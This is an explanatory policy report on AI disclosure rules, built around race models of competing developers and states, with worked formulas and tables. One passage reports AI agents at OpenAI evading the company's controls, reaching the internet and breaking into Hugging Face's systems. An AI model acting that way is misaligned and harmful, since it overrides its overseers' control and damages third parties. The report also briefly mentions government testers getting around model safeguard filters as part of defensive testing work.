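# Designing AI transparency and disclosure rules in light of race-model findings

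## What disclosure rules decide and why a race matters

AI disclosure rules are the laws, regulations and voluntary commitments under which AI companies report what their systems can do, what dangers the companies have found, and what has gone wrong. The most demanding rules apply to the few companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies compete with one another, and so do the governments of the countries they work in, so a report meant for officials or the public will often reach a competitor too. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such competitions. Some imply that competitors who learn about each other take more risks, while others imply that competitors can slow down together only if each can see what the others are doing.

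### Frontier developers and their internal models

A foundation model is an AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to train and can then be used in many applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains frontier models. The report's examples, from March 2025, came from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) and Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent).

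The public sees only the models that these companies release, while staff may work with newer ones for months beforehand. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Some of that delay is the time that testing takes, but a company may also have commercial reasons to hold a model back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. A company with such a model to itself could do research faster than its competitors. It would also prevent them from distilling the model, which means training a cheaper one on its outputs. The participants said that pressure to earn revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting could work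 against keeping models internal.

By late 2026, the gap between unreleased and public models seems to have become large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Anonymous sources cannot establish the size of the gap, but there is one piece of public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model.

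Companies use internal models to write code, generate training data and help design the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because it shapes which systems the public will get and how soon. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as the ones they sell. If they do not, they may discover a fault only when something fails. A rule that applies only at release can therefore miss a company's most advanced system, the one that matters most to both safety officials and competitors.

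### The four choices in a disclosure rule

Whoever writes a disclosure rule has to decide what developers report, when, to whom, and how anyone checks it.

The content of a disclosure may be capability, safety practice or incidents. A capability report states what a system can do, or how far a developer's research has advanced. Anthropic made one when it disclosed a leap in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released. A safety report covers the risks a developer has found, the precautions it takes or the incidents it has suffered. In practice, one report can reveal both kinds of information. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, recount that OpenAI said in July 2026 that some of its AI agents had evaded the company's own controls, got onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup.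 Any competitor who read this incident report also learned that OpenAI had agents capable of doing this. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, met the same problem with techniques for making a model behave as intended. They could not cleanly classify such techniques, which reduce risk but also contribute to the model's quality.

A rule can require disclosure at any point from before training starts to after an accident. Many developers already publish a document about each model when they release it. A rule can build on that practice, but it would then miss internal uses unconnected to any release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a report whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever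 comes sooner. Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce. Reports triggered by events contain more new information, but they depend on the developer to notice the event and admit it. A rule can also deliberately delay publication, so that regulators get information immediately and the public gets it some weeks later.

The main candidates to receive disclosures are the public, the home government (the one with authority over the developer), a trusted third party such as an independent testing organisation, and a rival state. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm and governments have limited staff. Kolt and colleagues would give governments everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. They would give other developers and independent experts only information on risks and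 precautions, and a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. A rival state can read anything disclosed to the public, so no one needs to list it as a recipient.

The remaining issue is how to check what developers disclose. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside has access to them. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record can later embarrass the company. But the risk of embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that expects an enormous gain from being first. Bommasani and colleagues want independent testing and legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing. Some outside testing already happens. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found ways around the filters,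 and the companies used those findings to strengthen them. Every such check also increases the number of people who know what a developer has.

### The case for transparency, and the difficulty

The ordinary case for disclosure is strong. Disclosure gives people time to prepare. Kolt and colleagues point out that if officials hear early that a model has new skill in cyberattack or biology, national security experts can order further tests or propose countermeasures. The same notice would let network defenders make repairs in time. Disclosure also holds companies to their promises, since outsiders can compare a published safety commitment with later conduct. Bommasani and colleagues hope that disclosure with independent checks would produce a "race to the top", in which cutting corners is visible and hurts the companies that do it. They cite energy companies as a warning, because these understood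 their effect on the climate better than policymakers did and did not fully share what they knew. Lawmakers also need the information to write sensible law. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not deal with foundation models at all, which Kolt and colleagues offer as an example of regulators being unprepared.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on the information they make public, gave them an average of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce them. California and some other jurisdictions have since begun to require reports. In September 2026, however, Merken and Scarcella found no general duty in US federal law for companies to disclose alarming behaviour they discover in testing, unless it leads to something like a data breach or a loss to investors.

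Public disclosure can create problems because competitors act on what they read. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that publicly reports moving a large share of its computing power to internal models. Its competitors may conclude that it is automating its own research, and feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only a rough summary and giving the figures to regulators, or to third parties who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Yet one of the four disclosures they rank as most useful and least risky is a broad account of how internal models' abilities differ from those of released ones, which is probably the item on their list that competitors would most want. The scheme of Kolt and colleagues has a similar problem. It reserves commercially sensitive details for governments, but it treats evidence of dangerous capabilities as risk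 information, which it shares with the other participating developers.

Competitors who know nothing about each other still guess, so secrecy does not remove the problem. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build it. Policymakers therefore have to judge a disclosure rule against what competitors would believe without it.

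### The vocabulary of race models

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals compete to develop a technology first and can gain speed by accepting more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early one about AI, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later generalized it. Two traders driving their vans to market along an icy road are in a similar position. Only one pitch is left, and the first to arrive gets it. Either can save time by driving faster than is safe, but if the van in front crashes, the road closes and neither of them trades that day. The quality of each van stands for a rival's capability, careful driving for its safety precautions, and the crash for a disaster that hurts everyone.

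An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side would want to change its own choice, given the other's. It need not be a good outcome. Both traders may drive dangerously fast and wish that both would slow down, yet still be right that slowing down alone means losing the pitch. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real competitors might reach an equilibrium by repeatedly making small cuts to their precautions in response to each other, until a further cut would no longer benefit either.

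The bleakest race model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. People who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) often assume they are in this situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing raises the risks to the racer itself and makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, restraint may be in each side's own interest. There can also be one equilibrium where both sides race and another where both hold back, in which case the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

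Enmity is how much worse off a competitor is when a rival wins safely than when the competitor wins. If the traders are sisters who share their takings, enmity is close to zero and neither has much reason to speed. If one trader cannot pay the rent without the pitch, enmity is high. At the top of Armstrong and colleagues' scale, a competitor is as badly off when a rival wins safely as when the disaster happens.

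Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is high on an empty road, where the slightly faster van nearly always arrives first, but lower on a road full of level crossings and roadworks, where luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high where a new technology improves on an existing one, and low where researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Frontier AI in 2026 looks closer to the first case, since each model improves on the last, but the right value for decisiveness is a matter of judgement.

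Models in which each side chooses only once usually compare three cases of information about capability. With no information, neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each side knows only its own capability. With public information, each side knows both.

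A public capability report tells competitors more about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their internal capabilities. The two models describe different situations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each company sets its speed before the race begins, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can watch each other during the race and slow down when they see a rival do so.

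### Races between firms and races between states

The mathematics often does not specify who the competitors are. Armstrong and colleagues write of "teams". Fudenberg and Koh have profit-maximising firms in mind but suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China, while Emery-Xu and colleagues model states pursuing a military technology. The difference is large for anyone designing a disclosure rule, because two firms in the same country are subject to a government that can demand reports, keep them confidential and punish false ones, while two rival states have no such authority over them.

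A firm that comes second loses profits and perhaps its independence, while a state that comes second may fear for its security, so enmity is probably higher between states, though this will vary from case to case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Fear that the balance of power is about to shift could make states quick to act in a crisis, even if the fear were groundless. They think AI makes this worse because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

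The same rule can therefore ease one race and intensify the other. Suppose American developers had to publish test results for their internal models. Each could then see that no domestic competitor had jumped ahead, and might find it easier to hold back. Officials in Beijing would see the same results and might decide to spend more. If the reports went only to Washington, Beijing would learn less, but the developers would not know each other's results. Washington is also a competitor, and officials who read of a breakthrough might press for more speed instead of more care. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, a careless disclosure could help start a race between states that is not yet fully under way.

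## One-shot race models: the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities

In a one-shot race model, each competitor decides once how careful to be, without seeing what its rivals choose. Models this simple can be solved exactly or nearly so, which lets us trace a result to the assumption behind it. This is useful because the best-known warning against sharing information about capabilities comes from a one-shot model and holds for only some races.

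### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

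The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 4, the strongest possible team is four points ahead of the weakest, and most gaps between teams are too large to close by dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat any fully careful rival by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams face the same problem and choose the same s. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if it loses, so winning is worth an extra s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

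If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team has little reason to cut corners because it will probably win anyway. A weak team gives up little by cutting corners because it would rarely win a careful race. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), capped at 1.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard must set its own just below s − Δ to overtake, and winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. If the leader were known to be more careful than that, the laggard would do better by overtaking.

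Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging the winner's 1 − s over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas simplify as follows.

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 if μ ≥ 2e |
| Private | x/(1 + e) | (1 + e)²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ 1 + e; otherwise 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) |
| Public | Δ/e | e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ e; otherwise 1 − μ/(3e) |

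Some worked values give a sense of the sizes involved.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is at its maximum of 1, the danger grows each time the teams learn more about capabilities. The paper is known for this finding, and its abstract states it without exceptions. But when enmity (e) is 0.5 and the capability parameter (μ) is 1, publishing every team's capability cuts the risk from 55.6% to 41.7%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, and suggest encouraging teams to share what they know if capability and enmity are both low, and keeping it secret if either is higher.

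The formulas also fix where the ranking changes. When μ is at least 1 + e, public information is the riskier of the two if μ is greater than ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). At enmity of 0.5 that threshold is about 1.67, and at 0.25 it is about 2.17. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which does not agree with the formulas. It would make private information the riskier at e = 1 and μ = 2, where the table has the opposite.)

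### Weak winners and close rivals

The averages hide two quite different kinds of dangerous race. With e still at 1 and μ at 2, two teams might have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader expects to win and chooses safety of 0.95, so the risk of disaster is 5%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind, so it chooses safety of only 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

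Suppose instead that the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1. With private information, the leader does not know how far behind its rival is, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and takes an unnecessary 40% risk. With public information, it sees the gap of 1.1, takes every precaution and still wins. Publishing capabilities therefore makes this race safe but the first one very dangerous.

The dominant effect depends on how often each kind of race occurs. A weak team can win only if every other team is even weaker, and with two teams the chance of that falls as 1/μ². For a close second, only one team has to be near the leader, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/μ. If e is 1 and μ doubles from 4 to 8, private-information risk drops to a quarter, from 8.3% to 2.1%, while public-information risk only halves, from 22.9% to 12.0%.

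Extra competitors widen the difference in risk between public and private information. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the public-information risk from 12.0% to 26.5%, because some team is more likely to be close behind the leader. The private-information risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. This matters for frontier AI, where there are more than two serious developers. At lower values of μ, extra teams raise the risk under private information too, so the result is not a general argument for having more developers.

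Public information is safer when enmity is low. With public information, the leader takes precautions of Δ/e, so halving enmity doubles them. With private information, precautions are x/(1 + e), which hardly changes as enmity falls. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk is 9.7% with public information and 39.4% with private information. The higher figure is surprising because these teams scarcely mind losing. They still take risks because their scores are so close together that a tiny cut in precautions would put a team ahead of many possible rivals. The result's dependence on such tiny cuts is a reason to be suspicious of the assumption that the highest score always wins.

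### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues were themselves cautious about how far the model could go. The abstract of the 2016 journal version makes its practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models. Emery-Xu and colleagues built one. They keep the same capabilities, precautions and enmity, now for two states, but a higher score only improves the odds. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

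exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is decisiveness. Economists call this a contest success function. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, which is Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The advantage a state gains by cutting precautions depends on m. If two states are equally capable, but one is fully careful and the other takes no precautions, their scores differ by one point. The reckless state then wins about 73% of the time when m is 1 and 99.75% of the time when m is 6. When m is 6, a state that is only a tenth of a point less careful than an equally capable rival wins about 65% of the time.

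Luck matters most when the two states are equally capable, which was the problem case under public information. If both know they are equal, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning is again worth s × e, and the expected loss from the cut is ε/2, because each state wins half the time. The expected gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me), whereas equal rivals in a race without luck abandon safety altogether. With luck and an enmity of 0.9, they choose safety of about 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6, and at m = 2 they take every precaution.

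Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the full model with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was safer than private information until m reached about 6, and more dangerous after that. They attribute this reversal to two opposing effects of luck, which matters more as m falls. The laggard wins more often, which increases the danger because laggards tend to be less careful. But cutting corners also gives less of an advantage, so every state has a reason to be more careful. States that know they are close in capability respond strongly to this second effect, because small differences were deciding the outcome between them. States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond slowly, because a low-capability state does not know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks that would be pointless if it knew.

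The settings in this simulation are less alarming than the crossing suggests. They match the last row of the table above, where a race with no luck is equally risky under private and public information, at 49.5%. The extra danger from publicity therefore appears above m = 6 and must then shrink to almost nothing as m keeps rising. A large increase in risk from publicity, like the 14.6 percentage points at e = 1 and μ = 4, also requires a wider spread of capabilities.

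Some other results are more general. Whenever there is any risk, it rises with decisiveness under both no information and private information. For public information, the paper proves only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. No information is never worse than private information. Once there is some luck in the race, states with private information and almost no enmity choose full safety, which resolves the puzzle about low enmity.

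Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps in early research and in novel fields, where it stops weak laggards from gambling. They think private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field. This is in some tension with rules that require the most disclosure for the most capable systems. If the race has become decisive by the time those systems exist, public reports on their capabilities would do the most harm.

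### Who can cause the disaster, and how bad it would be

Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is hard to accept for AI, since a developer in second place also trains and runs powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the loser's. Risk then rises in all three information cases, because each state alone is slowed by its precautions but gets only part of their benefit. With the same μ and enmity as before, no information and no luck, weighting the two states' precautions equally raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 56%.

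In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should worry less about the weakest competitors and more about the strongest, who are then the ones tempted to slacken on safety. They suggest giving the leader knowledge about safety as one remedy. A rule requiring developers to share safety reports could do that without anyone publishing a capability report.

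The basic versions of both models also set the value of a disaster at 0, so neither has a separate parameter for its severity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds one. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe can exceed the value of the race. The paper uses the same contest function but describes it in terms of uncertainty, which is 1/m.

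The formulas show how much luck helps when two states are evenly matched and losing the race is worth nothing to either. If m is 10, each will keep to a shared pause as long as the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If m is 5, the threshold is 0.8. But a mutual race can be stable under the same conditions. At m = 10, a state whose rival is racing will stop only if the harm would reach about 8.9 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either outcome can last, depending on whether each state expects the other to pause. In that range, each state needs to know the other's intentions rather than its capabilities.

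A worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. If a disaster is C times as bad as a safe win is good, and a rival's victory is worth nothing, the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' terms is 1/(1 + C). A state that puts C at 3 therefore behaves as if enmity were 0.25, whatever it feels about its rival. Safety reports might therefore help in a way that the models do not study. If a report of a frightening incident convinces every competitor that disaster is likely to be worse than they thought, they should race less hard, and publishing capabilities becomes less dangerous too. But the competitors have to share the belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that fears disaster to cut its own precautions when it faces a rival that fears it less.

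### What carries over to disclosure rules

No reporting rule can produce the "no information" case, the safest column in the table, because it requires that developers not know their own capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower limit on what real competitors know. A government could perhaps forbid developers to test their models, but then developers would not know the dangers either. Ignorance is also not always safe, since five teams with e = 1 and μ = 4 still run a 20% risk. A rule that keeps reports secret leaves developers with private information at best, so public reporting should be compared with the private column. Even that comparison is generous to secrecy, because competitors can test each other's released products and hire each other's staff.

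These models also give teams information only about capabilities. Teams infer each other's precautions from incentives, not from safety reports. The models therefore provide no direct case against publishing risks, precautions or incidents, except where a report reveals capability. There is an indirect warning in how the leader sets its safety level when capabilities are public. If a team with a narrow lead published proof that it was being very careful, a close rival would learn that it could overtake by being slightly less careful.

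These one-shot models hold each team's capabilities fixed. A team that discovers it is behind can cut its precautions, but it cannot hire more researchers or buy more chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. AI developers have more room to adjust. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that can quickly speed up their research by moving computing power to it from serving customers. News of a rival's progress can then lead a lab to speed up, which is called pursuit, as well as to cut safety. The one-shot models leave pursuit out, so they may understate the harm from a capability report.

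One-shot models may also miss a benefit of disclosure when reports contain the technical findings. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab would then slow to the pace that a rule binding all of them would set. An ordinary capability report, by contrast, shows rivals that a lab has a lead without giving them the means to catch up. Gan notes that in practice publication comes late, labs would withhold some research, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published. Gan also distinguishes publishing findings from monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety, which reveals no findings.

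In these models, the modeller sets what competitors know, so no competitor decides whether to disclose. Real competitors would disclose selectively. In the earlier example, the leader with 1.2 against 0.1 gains from publicity, since its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 1. The leader with 1.9 against 1.8 would want to keep quiet, since its payoff would fall from 0.95 to 0.1. Voluntary disclosure might therefore produce mostly harmless reports, at least until rivals started to treat silence as a sign of a close race. A mandatory rule forces competitors to publish the dangerous reports too. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the choice to disclose, and the possibility of spying, to later work.

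The most serious omission is time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot address how teams observe rivals and coordinate with them over time. Armstrong and colleagues partly concede that this matters when, after suggesting that teams might lock up their knowledge, they add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. A one-shot model includes the harm that information does to competitors who act alone but leaves out any agreement the same information might make possible, so it overstates the case against transparency wherever an agreement is realistic.

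### Recognising a close, decisive race

A public capability report is most likely to do harm when the leading competitors are close together, a small lead usually settles the race, and each would hate to see the other win. If one competitor is far ahead, or luck matters a lot, the same report can make everyone safer because laggards can see that a gamble is not worth taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with Cold War races, but a few cases chosen to fit a model cannot test it.

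To use this warning, an official would have to know roughly how close the competitors are and how large the decisiveness parameter m is. The official could measure closeness by giving the competitors' models the same tests. Decisiveness is much harder to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit this and suggest looking at how quickly competitors expect progress and how sure they are of the important technical facts.

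Expectations about a technology can be wrong, however. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about an emerging technology could make competitors cut corners needlessly. Their example was large language models, which they thought experts expected to remain decades away from human-level AI. Anyone who based a disclosure rule on that expectation would have had to reconsider it within three years, as such models began proving famous conjectures.

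The chance of catastrophe in Gan's model depends heavily on a similar parameter, which sets how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan did not measure this parameter, but assumed that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research and chose the value that would make them do so. That value implies that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and it gives a 75% chance of catastrophe in an illustrative scenario. Halving the parameter lowers the chance to 49% and doubling it raises the chance to 81%, and nobody has data that would rule out either.

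The decisiveness of the race, m, can also change. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. They add that a state may cut corners merely because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive. A capability report could strengthen that belief. If a developer announces that scaling up a known method has produced a large jump in ability, its competitors learn both where it stands and that the method works. They would then have good reason to think that whoever scales up next will win, even if they had previously thought the race less decisive.

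## Dynamic race models: the effect of seeing rivals slow down

Some AI executives say they would slow down if their competitors did the same. *Racing to Ruin* quotes two of them from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a one-shot model, nobody can act on such a condition. *IAEA Solution* (2022) points out that such a model also cannot show whether the threat of renewed racing would hold competitors to a slower pace.

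In a dynamic model, competitors act over time and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote two such models of AI development. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, a firm can only stop for good, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, from September, it can change its speed at any time.

### Stopping for good

Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop. Each earns continuous profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, called the frontier. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

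A firm that is level with a rival that has stopped will continue if another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster. It will stop once the monthly chance of disaster passes 3%. *Racing to Ruin* calls this point τᴿ and proves that, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past it.

The proof works backwards. If both firms reach τᴿ together and one stops, the other faces a rival that is no longer advancing, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that stopping will end the race, and it prefers that to going on. The argument would fail if the second firm could not see the first one stop.

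The ceiling can still be very high. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by about half in each unit. The ceiling is then 3.5 units, by which time the accumulated chance of disaster is 78%. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units, at an accumulated risk of 44%. Perfect visibility guarantees that this race ends, but it may end very late because each firm weighs the danger only against its own profits.

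### Slow detection

The paper next assumes that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, which averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Stopping first now puts a firm at a disadvantage, because its technology stands still while the rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing, which prolongs the danger.

If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper's main example has a discount rate of 0.1, a constant hazard of 1, and profits that grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's. Endless racing then becomes an equilibrium when the detection rate ω falls below 1/15. If time is measured in years, this means an average delay of 15 years, while the race carries a 63% chance of disaster in any one year. So if both firms are certain that the other is rational, even very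 slow monitoring rules out endless racing.

Faster detection also shortens the standoff that follows, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. If detection takes a month on average, outlasting the rival is worth about half a year's profit in this example. Each month that both keep racing costs each firm slightly more than that, so neither would hold out for long. As the detection delay shrinks, the frontier's overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion.

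### Low trust

Firms may not be certain that their rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* lets each firm suspect that the other is "crazy", meaning it will never stop, no matter what it sees. A rival that sincerely believed the danger was negligible would behave the same way.

When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At medium trust there are two equilibria, one in which rational firms stop immediately and one in which nobody ever stops. When trust is high, it is worth stopping first and hoping the rival follows. The chance that two rational firms race forever then has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

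Detection speed moves the boundaries between these zones, sometimes in an unhelpful direction. The paper illustrates this with firms that think the odds of a rival being rational are 0.09, about an 8% chance. The table applies the paper's formulas at three detection speeds and keeps the other parameters from the example above. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| Average delay in detection | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped on that date | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race for ever |
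|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 years | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

When a firm needs four years to confirm that its rival has stopped, two rational firms can agree to stop on a given day and both will do it. Either could keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, but racing for that long would be too risky. With a one-year delay, waiting for proof becomes the better choice, so both firms wait and neither stops. Neither will stop first, because that is still worse for it than racing. With a delay of 0.4 years, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, which makes stopping first better than racing.

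In this example, every equilibrium therefore ends in disaster when the detection delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, although slower detection would allow an agreed stop. With these parameters, the effect arises only if firms put the chance of a rational rival in a narrow range, between about 7% and 12%. Other parameters would move that range. A regulator worried about the effect has more reason to make monitoring very fast than to leave it slow.

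At 8% trust, even instant detection still allows equilibria in which two rational firms race forever up to 30% of the time. Below about 5% trust, no speed of detection prevents disaster. Evidence that a rival takes the danger seriously would help, and a safety report might provide some, though the paper does not model how trust arises.

### Pacing and the safety threshold

Companies are unlikely to promise to stop permanently, so Fudenberg and Koh let each firm in the September model choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. The frontier is hazardous only while it is above the threshold, so the hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

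Racing means both firms always go at full speed. Pacing means they advance the frontier only as fast as safety improves, so once the frontier is on the threshold, it stays there. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.25. When λ is below 0.25, the extra growth outweighs the risk, so pacing forever is not an equilibrium. When λ is above (1 − g)α = 0.5, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a leading firm would rather hold the frontier at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

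In that middle range, firms can sustain pacing through a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other has always done so, and races forever once it sees the other stop. Both would be worse off racing than pacing, but once a race has begun, neither gains by slowing down alone. The threat deters racing only if each firm can see when the other stops pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain.

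### The longest tolerable monitoring lag

Fudenberg and Koh represent the secrecy of internal models as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, so L is what this report calls a monitoring lag.

A firm that breaks from pacing can race unnoticed for L units of time. Its rival then sees what has happened and races too, but it stays behind by L(1 − g) for good. The lag is tolerable if this gamble is worth no more than continuing to pace. With the values above and a discount rate r of 1, pacing is worth 4/3. The value of cheating is

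(1 − x)/(λ + 0.25) + x/(λ + 0.5), where x = exp(−(λ + 0.25)L).

Setting the two equal gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

L\* = ln[3 / (4(1 − 4λ²))] / (λ + 0.25).

| Hazard λ above the threshold | Chance of disaster in one time unit | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | up to 22% | none |
| 0.30 | 26% | 0.29 |
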